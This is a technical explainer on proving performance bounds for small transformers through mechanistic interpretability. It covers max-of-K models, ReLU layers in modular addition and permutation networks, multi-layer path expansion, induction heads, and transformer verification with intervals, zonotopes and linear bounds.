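To test whether the four leftover matrices are just noise, Gross and colleagues filled them with random values, either by shuffling the actual entries or by drawing from a normal distribution, and repeated this 100 times. The largest row difference of the product averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The trained model's value was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so its leftover matrices aren't purely random.

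The errors are largest when both the final token and the attended token are large. Gross and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data. When the largest number in a random list is high, the gap between it and the second largest tends to be wider, so a small error in the scores is less likely to change the answer. Training would then have done less to reduce errors there.

The same researchers had seen preliminary signs, in models trained on modular addition, that replacing unexplained parts with random values made bounds worsen about as steeply as they do in the proofs. If that holds up, much of what looks like noise that can't be bounded in those models is structure that nobody has explained. They thought only a narrow range of explanations would leave a remainder that is truly random and still can't be bounded.

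In the max-of-K model, though, the objection seems factually right. A row difference of 1.85 is as harmless as one of 1.31, and a proof that multiplies out the table can confirm this, but confirming it with little computation is difficult. The random test doesn't help, because it needs the true row difference for comparison, and computing that requires the multiplication the proof is meant to avoid.

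On AXRP, Gross described two ways around the problem. One is to train the network further to shrink the noise and then prove something about the new network. Projects that Gross was advising in early 2025 were trying this. Further training can't remove all the noise, because numbers that are noise for one task may be useful for another.

The other idea came from Filan, who suggested computing a random sample of the table's entries and inferring that the rest are small too. Gross liked the suggestion but hadn't worked out the details. The same matrix can appear in several paths through a network, so it isn't obvious how to combine the samples. Sampling could also miss a few large entries, so the guarantee would only be statistical. Other researchers go further and use estimates that assume the unexplained parts are independent.

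### Why the output table resists

None of these methods worked for the output table, EVOU. Gross and colleagues reduced the computation needed to check the score table and the direct path to about $Vd$, but checking the output table still takes $V^2d$, so the computation for the whole proof also grows as $V^2d$.

The score table is easy to compress because it mainly encodes each token's size. The output table is harder to compress because it has to copy every token, and the simplest table that does this is the identity matrix. All the singular values of an identity matrix are equal, so removing one component leaves a remainder whose largest singular value is the same as before.

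EVOU is a 64-by-64 matrix that passes through only 32 dimensions, so it can't be an exact multiple of the identity. The model has to fit 64 tokens into those dimensions so that each still favours its own output. A proof that verifies this directly has to compare every attended token with every output, and each comparison takes $d$ multiplications.

Gross described a closely related problem on AXRP. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal, meaning they barely overlap. But measuring how much they overlap requires comparing them in pairs, and finding a much faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. If the vectors are instead chosen systematically, a general argument can limit their overlap, but ordinary training gives no such guarantee.

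Gross and colleagues thought that checking the output table would need a more sophisticated algorithm based on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. Each output's column of $U$ is a point in 32 dimensions. If a token raises its own logit above all the others, that output's point must lie outside the convex hull of the other points. They were still analysing this approach when they wrote the paper. They attributed the obstacle partly to a gap in interpretability, since nobody had explained how the trained weights copy 64 tokens through 32 dimensions.

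### Do better explanations give better bounds?

If understanding a model makes short proofs possible, a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. The score table allows a test of this, because some of the 151 models fit the low-rank description better than others. The ratio of the first singular value to the second measures the fit, and it averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130.

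Gross and colleagues compared this ratio with the tightness of several types of proof and found that bounds tend to be tighter in models where the ratio is higher. The trend is clearest for proofs that bound the remainder by its first singular value. For these, the best-fitting line is

$$\text{tightness} = 0.44 + 0.00020 \times \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.41, which means that the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between models. For models with longer lists or a larger vocabulary, $R^2$ ranges from 0.22 to 0.42.

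This correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some correlation was almost guaranteed when these proofs subtract an error proportional to the second singular value from a lead proportional to the first. The effect is also small, at about 2.6 percentage points for a model one standard deviation above the average ratio. More than half of the variation comes from something else, perhaps the output table or the direct path.

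The pattern reverses across different types of proof, where the shortest proofs rely on the most detailed explanations and have the loosest bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A shorter proof compresses the model's behaviour more and so loses more information, however good the explanation. Judging an explanation therefore requires comparing proofs of similar length.

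Trying to shorten a proof also shows which facts about the model the proof needs. The low-rank proofs use the numbers in $c$ and $r$, but Gross pointed out that none of them uses one of the table's most noticeable features, that the scores rise roughly linearly with the size of the token. Finding which variant gives the best bound can also reveal structure. For example, if subtracting an average row helps with the direct path, the token embeddings must share a common component that $U$ doesn't filter out.

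Findings like these have encouraged people to use proofs as a general test of interpretability research. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to assess any explanation of a model's mechanism, whatever method produced it. It measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof.

In the score table, the proofs that certify 67.5% and 31.6% rely on the same explanation, that one simple product determines the scores and the rest is small. They differ only in how they bound the rest. This makes the test ambiguous, because a poor bound can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is right but the proof can't confirm without heavy computation that the rest is small.

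Gross and colleagues would probably count the second case as a failure of understanding too, because they regard obstacles to proofs as obstacles to understanding networks. On that view, someone who can't say why the leftovers don't accumulate hasn't fully explained the model. But they also suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation that a person could follow. If so, better interpretability wouldn't shorten those proofs.

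## What changes when the model has an MLP layer?

Each neuron in an MLP layer adds up numbers from the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to the total and writes the result back. The max-of-K models have no MLP layer, and Gross and colleagues left MLPs for future work. Gross said on the AXRP podcast that in the projects that followed, the nonlinear functions seemed to be the hardest parts of a network to compress.

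### Why a neuron's output doesn't split

A ReLU neuron outputs its total input if that total is positive, and 0 otherwise. For given attention weights, the total is a sum with one contribution per token, so path expansion works up to the neuron's input but fails at its output. This table shows a neuron that receives either −1 or +1 from each of two tokens.

| First token | Second token | Total $x$ | $x/2$ | $\lvert x\rvert/2$ | ReLU output |
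|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Changing the first token's contribution from −1 to +1 always raises the total by 2. But it raises the output by 2 if the second token contributes +1, and by nothing if the second token contributes −1. No sum of one term for each token can do this, so the proof needs a separate value for every pair. With $n$ tokens it needs a value for every combination of $n$ tokens, which brings back the exponential growth. (If the neuron squared its total instead, each term would involve at most two tokens, which is the appeal of replacing MLPs with polynomials.)

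The cubic proof avoids a similar problem with softmax by using a ratio that can only rise or only fall as one token replaces another. But an MLP layer adds up hundreds of ReLUs with positive and negative weights, and this sum can rise and fall many times.

A proof could also treat each combination of active and inactive neurons as a separate case, since the layer is linear within each one. Gross agreed with Filan that working through all the ways the nonlinearities might interact is basically the same as running the model on every input.

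The middle columns of the table show that only the absolute-value part of each ReLU is difficult to handle. For any total $x$, $\text{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$. The $x/2$ term is linear, so it splits into one term per token, and a proof can store it in a pair table.

### Adding two numbers on a circle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a way to handle the absolute value in one kind of model. Their transformers add two numbers modulo 59, which means that the count returns to 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each model has one layer with 512 neurons. The attention weights are fixed at one half for each number, so there is no softmax to deal with. The logit of answer $c$ is approximately

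$$\ell_c \approx \sum_{i=1}^{512} W_{ci}\; \text{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac12 T_{ia} + \tfrac12 T_{ib}\Big)$$

where $T$ gives the effect of each number on each neuron and $W$ the effect of each neuron on each answer. The formula leaves out the route around the MLP, which in most of the models accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the logits.

Each input is a pair of tokens, so there are only $59^2 = 3{,}481$ inputs and brute force is easy. A shorter proof must avoid checking every pair.

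Earlier work had established what goes into the MLP and what comes out. The model places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $ka$, where $k$ is a whole number times $2\pi/59$. It does this for a few whole numbers, called key frequencies, which are 12, 18, 21 and 22 in the model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely. Averaging the positions of $a$ and $b$ gives the midpoint between them, which lies in the direction $k(a+b)/2$ or exactly opposite. The MLP doubles this angle to $k(a+b)$, and the output weights compare the result with $kc$ for each answer $c$. For each frequency, the logit is then proportional to

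$$\big|\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a-b)\big)\big|\;\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Zhong and colleagues, who named this the "pizza" algorithm in 2023, had confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input. That didn't explain how the neurons do it.

Yip and colleagues found three regularities in the weights. Most neurons respond almost entirely to one frequency. Each neuron also has a phase $\phi_i$, an angle that shifts its response around the circle, and the phase of its output weights is almost exactly twice that of its input weights. Finally, the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The neurons for one frequency therefore add up to roughly

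$$\sum_i w_i\; \text{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi_i\big)\big]\,\cos(kc + 2\phi_i)$$

times the factor $|\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a-b))|$, which can move outside the ReLU because it is never negative. With more and more evenly spread neurons, this sum approaches an integral over all phases, and the integral has an exact value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\big)\big]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

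To see why, we can substitute $\theta = \phi + \tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)$. The shifted range of integration still covers one full circle, so the integral's value doesn't change. The ReLU becomes $\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta)$, which no longer contains the input, so changing the input only changes which neuron corresponds to each $\theta$. The other factor becomes $\cos(2\theta - k(a+b-c))$. Expanding that cosine gives a sine term that integrates to zero and a cosine term equal to $\cos(k(a+b-c))$ times $\int \text{ReLU}(\cos\theta)\cos 2\theta\, d\theta = 2/3$.

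*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) prove that idealized ReLU networks built from such waves with random phases almost certainly give the right answer if they have enough neurons. For a trained network with a fixed number of neurons, a proof has to bound the difference between the sum and the integral.

### Bounding the error of the sum

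Each neuron can be seen as a rectangle under a curve $h$, with its weight as the width and $h(\phi_i)$ as the height. The curve for the absolute-value half never has a slope steeper than 2, whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are. Within each rectangle, the curve can therefore differ from $h(\phi_i)$ by at most twice the distance from $\phi_i$, so

$$\Big|\int h(\phi)\,d\phi - \sum_i w_i h(\phi_i)\Big| \le 2\sum_i \int_{\text{rectangle } i} |\phi - \phi_i|\, d\phi$$

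The right-hand side contains neither the input nor the answer, so one pass over the neurons bounds the error for all $59^3 = 205{,}379$ combinations of two inputs and an answer. Yip and colleagues add a second term for output phases that aren't exactly twice the input phases. They also fold the circle in half, which makes the rectangles narrower and the bound tighter.

Running the MLP on every pair would take about 456 million multiplications, since its two matrices hold 131,072 weights. The error formula has a few terms for each of the 512 neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the proof's savings, because the formula takes the phases as given, and Yip and colleagues had not yet written a description of the whole model that a proof could check in linear time.

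The table gives the error as a fraction of the integral's average size. An approximation with an error of 1 would be no better than replacing the integral with zero.

| Frequency | Actual error, by brute force | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 10 to 16 times the actual errors, mainly because the rectangles don't line up with the neurons. For frequency 12, the mean gap between phases is 0.054, which implies about 116 neurons. If these neurons had equal weights and even spacing, the error from the rectangles would be at most about 0.10, whereas the actual weights give 0.54. Errors in neighbouring regions partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues didn't know how to compute that cancellation efficiently.

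These numbers don't give a bound on accuracy. For a rough check, suppose that the four frequencies are equally strong and $a = b$, so that each frequency adds 1 to the score of the right answer. The right answer then scores 4, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which differ from it by 19, score about 1.9, leaving a gap of 2.1. The errors that the bounds allow could change that gap by about 2.8, so the bounds would have to be about a quarter tighter to prove that the model answers correctly.

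They also leave out several parts of the model, including the neurons' biases and smaller frequencies. The smaller frequencies affect the answers. When $k(a-b)$ is close to $\pi$, the factor $|\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a-b))|$ is close to zero, so the pizza formula hardly distinguishes the answers. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons have a weaker component at twice their main frequency, which makes up for this. The pizza formula explains 86% of the variation in the full logits, but the same formula without the $|\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a-b))|$ factor explains 98%.

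The pattern appears in many models, but not all. Of 151 models trained from different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Those 100 models had 358 key frequencies in total, and for 82% of these, the sum was within 0.1 of the integral (before dividing by the integral's average size of 0.85). The median bound in these cases was 0.40, slightly less than half the trivial bound of 0.85.

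### Combining permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) did obtain accuracy bounds, for networks with 128 ReLU neurons and no attention. The task is to combine two elements of a group, a set of operations that can be carried out one after another and undone. The paper's main example is the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings $x$ and $y$, the network must output the single reordering $xy$ that has the same effect as applying both in turn, so there are $120^2 = 14{,}400$ inputs.

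*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that such networks turn each element into a matrix and use their ReLUs to multiply the matrices. Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the ReLU computation itself. They found that the neurons are organized around a small set of points that the matrices rearrange.

In the simplest case, there are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, one for each object. Each reordering $x$ has a matrix $\rho(x)$ that rotates or reflects the space so that the points change places in the same way. There is one neuron, or a group acting as one, for every pair of points $s$ and $s'$, including pairs of a point with itself, so a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons. They all share a direction $v$. The logit of answer $z$ is then approximately

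$$-\sum_{s,\,s'} s^T\rho(z)\,s'\; \text{ReLU}\big[s^T\rho(x)\,v - v^T\rho(y)\,s'\big]$$

As in modular addition, relabelling removes the input from the ReLU. Undoing $x$ moves each point $s$ to another point in the set, and applying $y$ does the same to $s'$. Because the sum covers every pair, we can rename the points without changing the total, which gives

$$-\sum_{s,\,s'} s^T\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,s'\; \text{ReLU}\big[v^T(s - s')\big]$$

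The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which leaves every point in place exactly when $z = xy$. In that case, each term multiplies a ReLU by minus the overlap between $s$ and $s'$. When $s$ and $s'$ are the same point, their overlap is 1 but the ReLU is zero, so the term is zero. Two different points have an overlap of −1/4, so every active neuron contributes positively to the right answer. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some points onto others, so some active neurons have an overlap of 1 and contribute negatively.

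All 14,400 inputs therefore produce the same logits, attached to different answers. Unlike the integral, this is exact with a finite number of neurons.

### From the mechanism to an accuracy bound

The proof takes the trained weights and a description that assigns each neuron to a pair of points. It builds an idealized network that follows the formula exactly, checks that the points map onto each other, and runs the network once to find the margin between the correct answer's logit and the next highest. This margin is the same for every input. For each input, the proof then bounds how far the trained network's logits can be from the idealized ones, and counts the input as correct if the margin is larger than that bound. As in the max-of-K proofs, a wrong description can only lower the bound on accuracy.

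Brute force takes on the order of $128 \times 120^3$ steps, or about 221 million, because it computes 120 logits for each input. The proof takes on the order of $128 \times 120^2$ steps, or about 1.8 million. It still goes through every pair of inputs to measure the difference between the two networks, but it doesn't compare all the answers for each pair. In practice, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds, a much smaller speedup than the factor of 120 in the leading terms.

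Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, and their average accuracy was 100% to the precision reported. The proof certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. For most of the others it certified nothing, so the average bound was 50.4%. When the researchers inspected the weights, they found that another 45 networks didn't fit the explanation. In some of these, the direction $v$ varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of points were missing. Either defect makes the relabelling invalid. The average bound for the 55 networks that did fit was 91.7%.

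On other groups, more networks deviated from the explanation: 48% for the reorderings of four objects and 78% for the 60 rotations of an icosahedron. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the networks' cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability they assign to the right answer, but the bounds weren't meaningful.

The failures were informative because other tests had missed them. An earlier explanation held that each neuron treats group elements alike if they belong to the same block, called a coset. A proof based on this explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Experiments that altered the weights or activations had seemed to support the explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on addition modulo 53, a group with no nontrivial cosets. They do not treat the 0% bound as a refutation, since the translation of the explanation into a proof may have used unnecessarily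 harsh worst cases.

### Would the method survive without symmetry?

Both arguments need a symmetry that lets a change of input act as a relabelling of the neurons. Without one, the input stays inside the ReLU, and the proof must again check combinations. Filan objected that modular addition and group multiplication are unusually symmetric, while language doesn't seem to be. Gross replied that the useful kind of symmetry is broader than rotations and reflections. It means that some details don't matter and that different cases get the same treatment, as synonyms might. Such symmetry is plausible in any network that generalizes, but a proof needs a precise symmetry and a bound on every deviation from it. As of the interview in early 2025, Gross's team had not yet looked for such symmetries in a language model.

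The modular addition proof also relies on neurons with a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training doesn't always produce them, at least in a network with only one neuron. The bound would still be valid for a network without them, but probably useless.

The choice of ReLU matters less. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that networks trained with ReLU still worked perfectly when it was replaced with various other functions. The learned solution seems to depend on the part of the function that treats positive and negative totals alike, which for ReLU is the absolute value. This fits the substitution argument, where the choice of function affects only the constant 2/3, though a different function would still need a new error bound.

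The limit of two inputs may be the most restrictive condition. The midpoint of two positions on a circle always lies along half the sum of their angles, which is why doubling works. The average of three positions has no such relationship to the sum, so the argument fails. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a ReLU network that adds $m$ numbers by a related method, using a formula with between $m2^m$ and $13m2^m$ terms, or at least about 21 million for 20 numbers. Other networks may need fewer neurons, but this construction does not suggest a short proof for long inputs.

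In an ordinary transformer, the attention weights also vary with the input, so each neuron receives a varying mixture of tokens. Neither case study covers this, because the modular addition models have fixed attention and the group networks have none.

### Bounds that don't need a symmetry

A more general method uses the MLP's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify any change in its input. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) uses this to prove that a model's output stays the same for every input in a specified set. The method requires no explanation of the neurons, and it suits proofs of unchanged output because the changes reaching the MLP can be small. In modular addition, the right answer changes with almost every change of input, so limiting how much the output can vary does little to show that it is right. *Certified Mechanistic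 Interpretability* (2026) also restricts the range of inputs, extending findings about a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* stays closer to the original approach. A crosscoder is trained to describe a network's activations at several layers as a combination of features from one shared list, with only a few features active at a time. A neuron's input is then a sum of contributions from features instead of tokens. The proof keeps only the largest contribution and treats the rest as error, which avoids checking combinations of features. This is valid because changing a ReLU's input by some amount changes its output by at most that amount. If the largest feature contributes 3 and the others contribute 0.5 and −0.2, the error is at most 0.7, so the output is between 2.3 and 3.7.

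The bound is useful only if one feature dominates. In ordinary crosscoders for a language model with 33 million parameters, the largest feature accounts for an average of 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, so the rest is more than twice as large as the part the proof tracks. Penalizing the smaller contributions during training raised the share to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's error in reconstructing activations, and to 80% with about 20% more error.

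In one MLP layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The interactions between features therefore depend partly on how researchers choose the features, and researchers can choose ones that make proofs easier. But the 63% is an empirical measurement, so it doesn't bound the worst case. The paper reports a nontrivial bound for a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model.

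The claim is also weaker than in the max-of-K proofs. Gross explained on AXRP that a crosscoder proof has to list the active features for every item in a chosen dataset. The proof therefore bounds the model's loss only on that dataset.

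## How can a proof handle several layers one at a time?

The transformers in these proofs have at most one attention layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each one takes as input a residual stream that all the earlier ones have changed. Path expansion still works for such a model, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and the attention weights in later layers depend on more and more tokens.

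### Counting the paths

Suppose for now that the attention weights are fixed numbers and the model has no MLP layers. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the $H$ heads or skips the layer along the residual stream. This gives $1 + H$ choices per layer and $(1+H)^L$ paths through $L$ layers. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, like the smallest GPT-2, has $13^{12}$ paths, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$.

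Most of these paths are long. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) shows that $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths go through exactly $l$ heads, so in the 12-layer model more than three quarters of the paths go through at least 11 heads, and only 9,649 go through two or fewer.

Dong and colleagues also argue that short paths account for most of what the network computes. They proved that if the weights are small enough, stacked attention layers without skip connections or MLPs quickly make the outputs at all positions nearly identical. A long path therefore carries little information that distinguishes one position from another. A proof could use this with an upper limit on the long paths' total contribution, but Dong and colleagues call the limit they can derive for networks with skip connections "vacuously large".

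Fortunately, a proof doesn't need to list the paths. Take three layers with one head each, and write $C$, $B$ and $A$ for what the first, second and third heads do to the stream. The output is

$$(I+A)(I+B)(I+C)\,x$$

Multiplying this out gives the eight terms $I$, $A$, $B$, $C$, $AB$, $AC$, $BC$ and $ABC$. We can get the same result by applying the layers in order, computing $x_1 = x + Cx$, then $x_2 = x_1 + Bx_1$, then $x_3 = x_2 + Ax_2$. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the numbers 2, 3 and 4 and $x$ is 1, the three steps give 5, 20 and 60, and the eight terms also add up to 60. This is dynamic programming again, since the stream after each layer stores the sum of all the paths so far. The 12-layer model needs 144 head computations this way.

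Handling the layers one at a time saves computation but doesn't tighten a worst-case bound. Suppose the proof uses only the fact that each head can magnify its input by at most a factor $c$. Each layer can then magnify the stream by at most $1 + Hc$, and $L$ layers by at most $(1+Hc)^L$. Bounding every path separately and adding the bounds gives the same number. With 12 layers, 12 heads and $c = 0.1$, the bound is about 12,900, however much the heads' outputs cancel in practice.

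### Why the attention weights can't stay fixed

In a real model, the second layer computes its attention scores from a stream that the first layer has already changed. Write $u_i$ for what a first-layer head adds at position $i$. Leaving out the division by a constant, the second-layer score that the final position $q$ gives to position $j$ is

$$(h_q + u_q)\, Q_2 K_2^T\, (h_j + u_j)^T$$

which multiplies out into four terms. Elhage and colleagues use the name Q-composition for a first-layer head's influence on a later query, and K-composition for its influence on a later key.

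| Term | What it compares | Tokens involved |
|---|---|---|
| $h_q$ with $h_j$ | The final token with token $j$ | 2 |
| $h_q$ with $u_j$ (K-composition) | The final token with a token that the first layer moved to $j$ | 3 |
| $u_q$ with $h_j$ (Q-composition) | A token that the first layer moved to $q$ with token $j$ | 3 |
| $u_q$ with $u_j$ (both) | Two moved tokens | 4 |

These counts leave out the first layer's softmax denominators, which involve every token that its head can attend to.

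In V-composition, the second head moves information that the first head has already moved. The pair acts like a single "virtual head", whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. V-composition adds one token to the count, because the vector that the second head copies from position $j$ also contains a token that the first head brought there.

In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) worked out how fast the interaction order grows with depth in a simplified network without softmax, normalization or activation functions. After $L$ layers, each term combines the token at the output position with $(3^L - 1)/2$ others. If we also count the predicted token, the interaction order is 3 for one layer, which matches the skip-trigrams, 6 for two layers and 15 for three. At 12 layers, it would exceed 265,000.

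A vocabulary of 64 gives about $6.9 \times 10^{10}$ combinations of six tokens, roughly 4,000 times the number of four-token sequences. Checking every combination for a two-layer max-of-K model would therefore take far more work than brute force.

*InfoFlow* (2026) proves that a particular task is easy for a two-layer transformer but hard for a one-layer one. Its proof constructs two sequences that have different correct outputs but become almost indistinguishable after a single attention layer.

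### How much longer paths matter on average

Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of different lengths contribute in a two-layer attention-only language model. They froze the attention weights at their values from a normal run, then ran the model again and saved the heads' outputs without adding them to the stream. This left only the direct path. In the next run, they added the saved outputs to the stream. The heads had read only the embeddings when they produced these outputs, so this run included paths through at most one head.

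At each step they recorded the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. The differences between the runs show how much each additional order of terms lowers the loss. Adding the virtual heads, which are the second-order terms, lowered it by a fairly small amount in this model. The researchers concluded that they should focus on the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer.

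This helps in deciding what a proof should track. With 12 heads in each of two layers, 144 of the 169 paths go through two heads. A proof might track the other 25 paths closely and use a rough bound for the 144 virtual heads. But that bound can't come from the measurement, which is an average over ordinary text, because the bound must hold for every input.

The frozen weights come from a normal run, so they already include everything the first layer did to the second layer's scores. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effects of Q-composition or K-composition, even though K-composition produces the most interesting behaviour in the same model.

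### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, it predicts "cat" after "red cat blue dog red". A single attention layer has trouble with this because its score for "cat" depends on the final "red", "cat" and their positions, but not on the token before "cat".

Two layers can do this. A first-layer head attends from each position to the previous one and copies that token forward, so the position of "cat" also contains the information that "red" came before it. At the final "red", a second-layer head uses this information to attend to the position of "cat" and raises the logit of "cat".

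Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer models. These heads also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so they don't depend on which words usually go together. The researchers first reported that, in the model they studied closely, the only significant composition was with one previous-token head. They later fixed a bug in that analysis and found that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

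We can use an idealized induction head to see what a two-layer proof might look like. If the first head attended only to the previous token, the K-composition part of the score for position $j$ would be an entry of a new pair table,

$$M = E\, Q_2 K_2^T\, (E V_1 O_1)^T$$

with the final token as the row and the token before position $j$ as the column. A second pair table would give the effect of token $j$ on the logits. The mechanism involves four tokens (the final one, the attended one, the one before it and the output), but the proof could still work with tables over pairs.

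However, the theorem about pure sequences doesn't carry over. In a one-layer model, each token determines both its own attention weight and its own effect on the logits. Here, the token at position $j$ determines the effect at $j$ but the score at $j + 1$, so replacing it changes two positions, and the ratio argument no longer applies as it stands.

Instead, the proof could summarize the first layer in one number, $\delta$, by showing that the first head always gives at least $1 - \delta$ of its attention to the previous token. The head's output is a weighted average, so each K-composition score would then differ from its ideal value by at most $\delta$ times the spread of its row in $M$. In the invented example below, a match adds 10 to the score and anything else adds 0. One of the 20 positions is a match.

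| Stray attention in the first layer, $\delta$ | Lowest score for the match | Highest score for the others | Guaranteed attention on the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 95.5% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 28.0% |

If $\delta$ is small, the second layer can tolerate the first layer's imprecision, and the proof doesn't have to list the sequences that cause it. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that all 19 other positions have stray attention on "red", although a previous-token head's stray attention mostly goes to nearby tokens. A trained model would also have the three other terms in the score and other heads writing to the same stream, and the proof would have to bound the worst case for each.

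*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) offers some hope for larger models. It reports that, in the right coordinates, attention scores in GPT-2 typically have only a few important terms, and it uses these terms to trace which earlier heads influence a later one. But this analysis is based on the model's activations on particular prompts, and a proof would have to bound the remaining terms for every input.

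### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Research on neural network verification has developed more general summaries to pass from layer to layer. (Some researchers pass averages instead.)

The simplest bound to pass from one layer to the next is an interval, which gives a lowest and a highest value for each number in the residual stream. Intervals are easy to compute but don't record how the numbers are related. Suppose a number $x$ is between −1 and 1, and a layer adds $-x/2$ to it. The result is $x/2$, which is between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic adds the ranges $[-1, 1]$ and $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and gets $[-1.5, 1.5]$, because it treats $x$ and $-x/2$ as unrelated. After 12 such layers, the true range is about ±0.0002 and the interval is about ±130. The residual stream makes this problem worse because every layer adds its output to its input.

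A zonotope tracks these relationships. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and moving along each of several fixed directions, called generators, by any amount from −1 to 1. In the example, $x$ is $0 + \alpha$ with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, and the layer adds $-\alpha/2$, so the sum is exactly $\alpha/2$.

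Any linear step maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. A nonlinear function such as ReLU can turn a zonotope into a different shape, so the verifier encloses the result in a new zonotope, usually with more generators. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) recommends removing some generators to keep the computation fast. It traces zonotopes in verification to work by Girard in 2005 and their first use on neural networks to Gehr and colleagues in 2018.

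Linear bounds also preserve relationships. For each number in the network, the verifier stores two linear functions of the original input, one never above the number and one never below it. For example, if $x$ is between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is between 0 and $(x+1)/2$.

### Bounding one attention layer

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the first such verifier for transformers. Their models classify the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative. The verifier tries to prove that the classification stays the same when the embeddings of one or two words move anywhere within a small distance of their original values.

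Attention is the hardest part because it multiplies and divides quantities that are all uncertain. The verifier handles it in five steps.

1. Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the stream, so their bounds follow directly from the stream's bounds.
2. Each attention score is a sum of products $xy$, with $x$ from the query and $y$ from the key. If $x$ is between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, then $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ and $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$ can't be negative. Multiplying these out gives linear bounds on the product:

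$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

3. Softmax takes the exponential of each score. The exponential curve bends upwards, so a straight line that joins two of its points lies above the curve between them, and a tangent lies below it.
4. Adding up the exponentials gives bounds on the denominator. The verifier bounds one divided by the denominator with two more lines, then multiplies by each exponential using the formula from step 2.
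5. The head's output is a sum of attention weights times values. Both are uncertain, so the verifier uses the product formula again and adds up the results over all positions.

For example, if $x$ is between 1 and 3 and $y$ is between 2 and 4, the product is between 2 and 12. At $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, where the product is 6, the linear bounds narrow the range to between 5 and 7.

The result is a pair of linear bounds on the layer's output in terms of the original embeddings. The verifier passes these bounds to the next layer. After the last layer, it uses the final bounds to find the worst embedding in the region. If the right class still scores higher there, the answer can't change anywhere in the region.

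Shi and colleagues tested this on models trained on Yelp reviews. The table shows how far one word's embedding can move, on average, before the verifier can no longer guarantee the answer. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer, which no valid guarantee can exceed.

| Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
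|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

With intervals, each extra layer shrinks the certified distance by a factor of hundreds or more. Linear bounds do much better, but the distance still shrinks by a factor of two or three per layer, even though the models themselves become no more fragile. It shrank less on a second set of reviews. The researchers stopped at three layers and left out pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly at the time.

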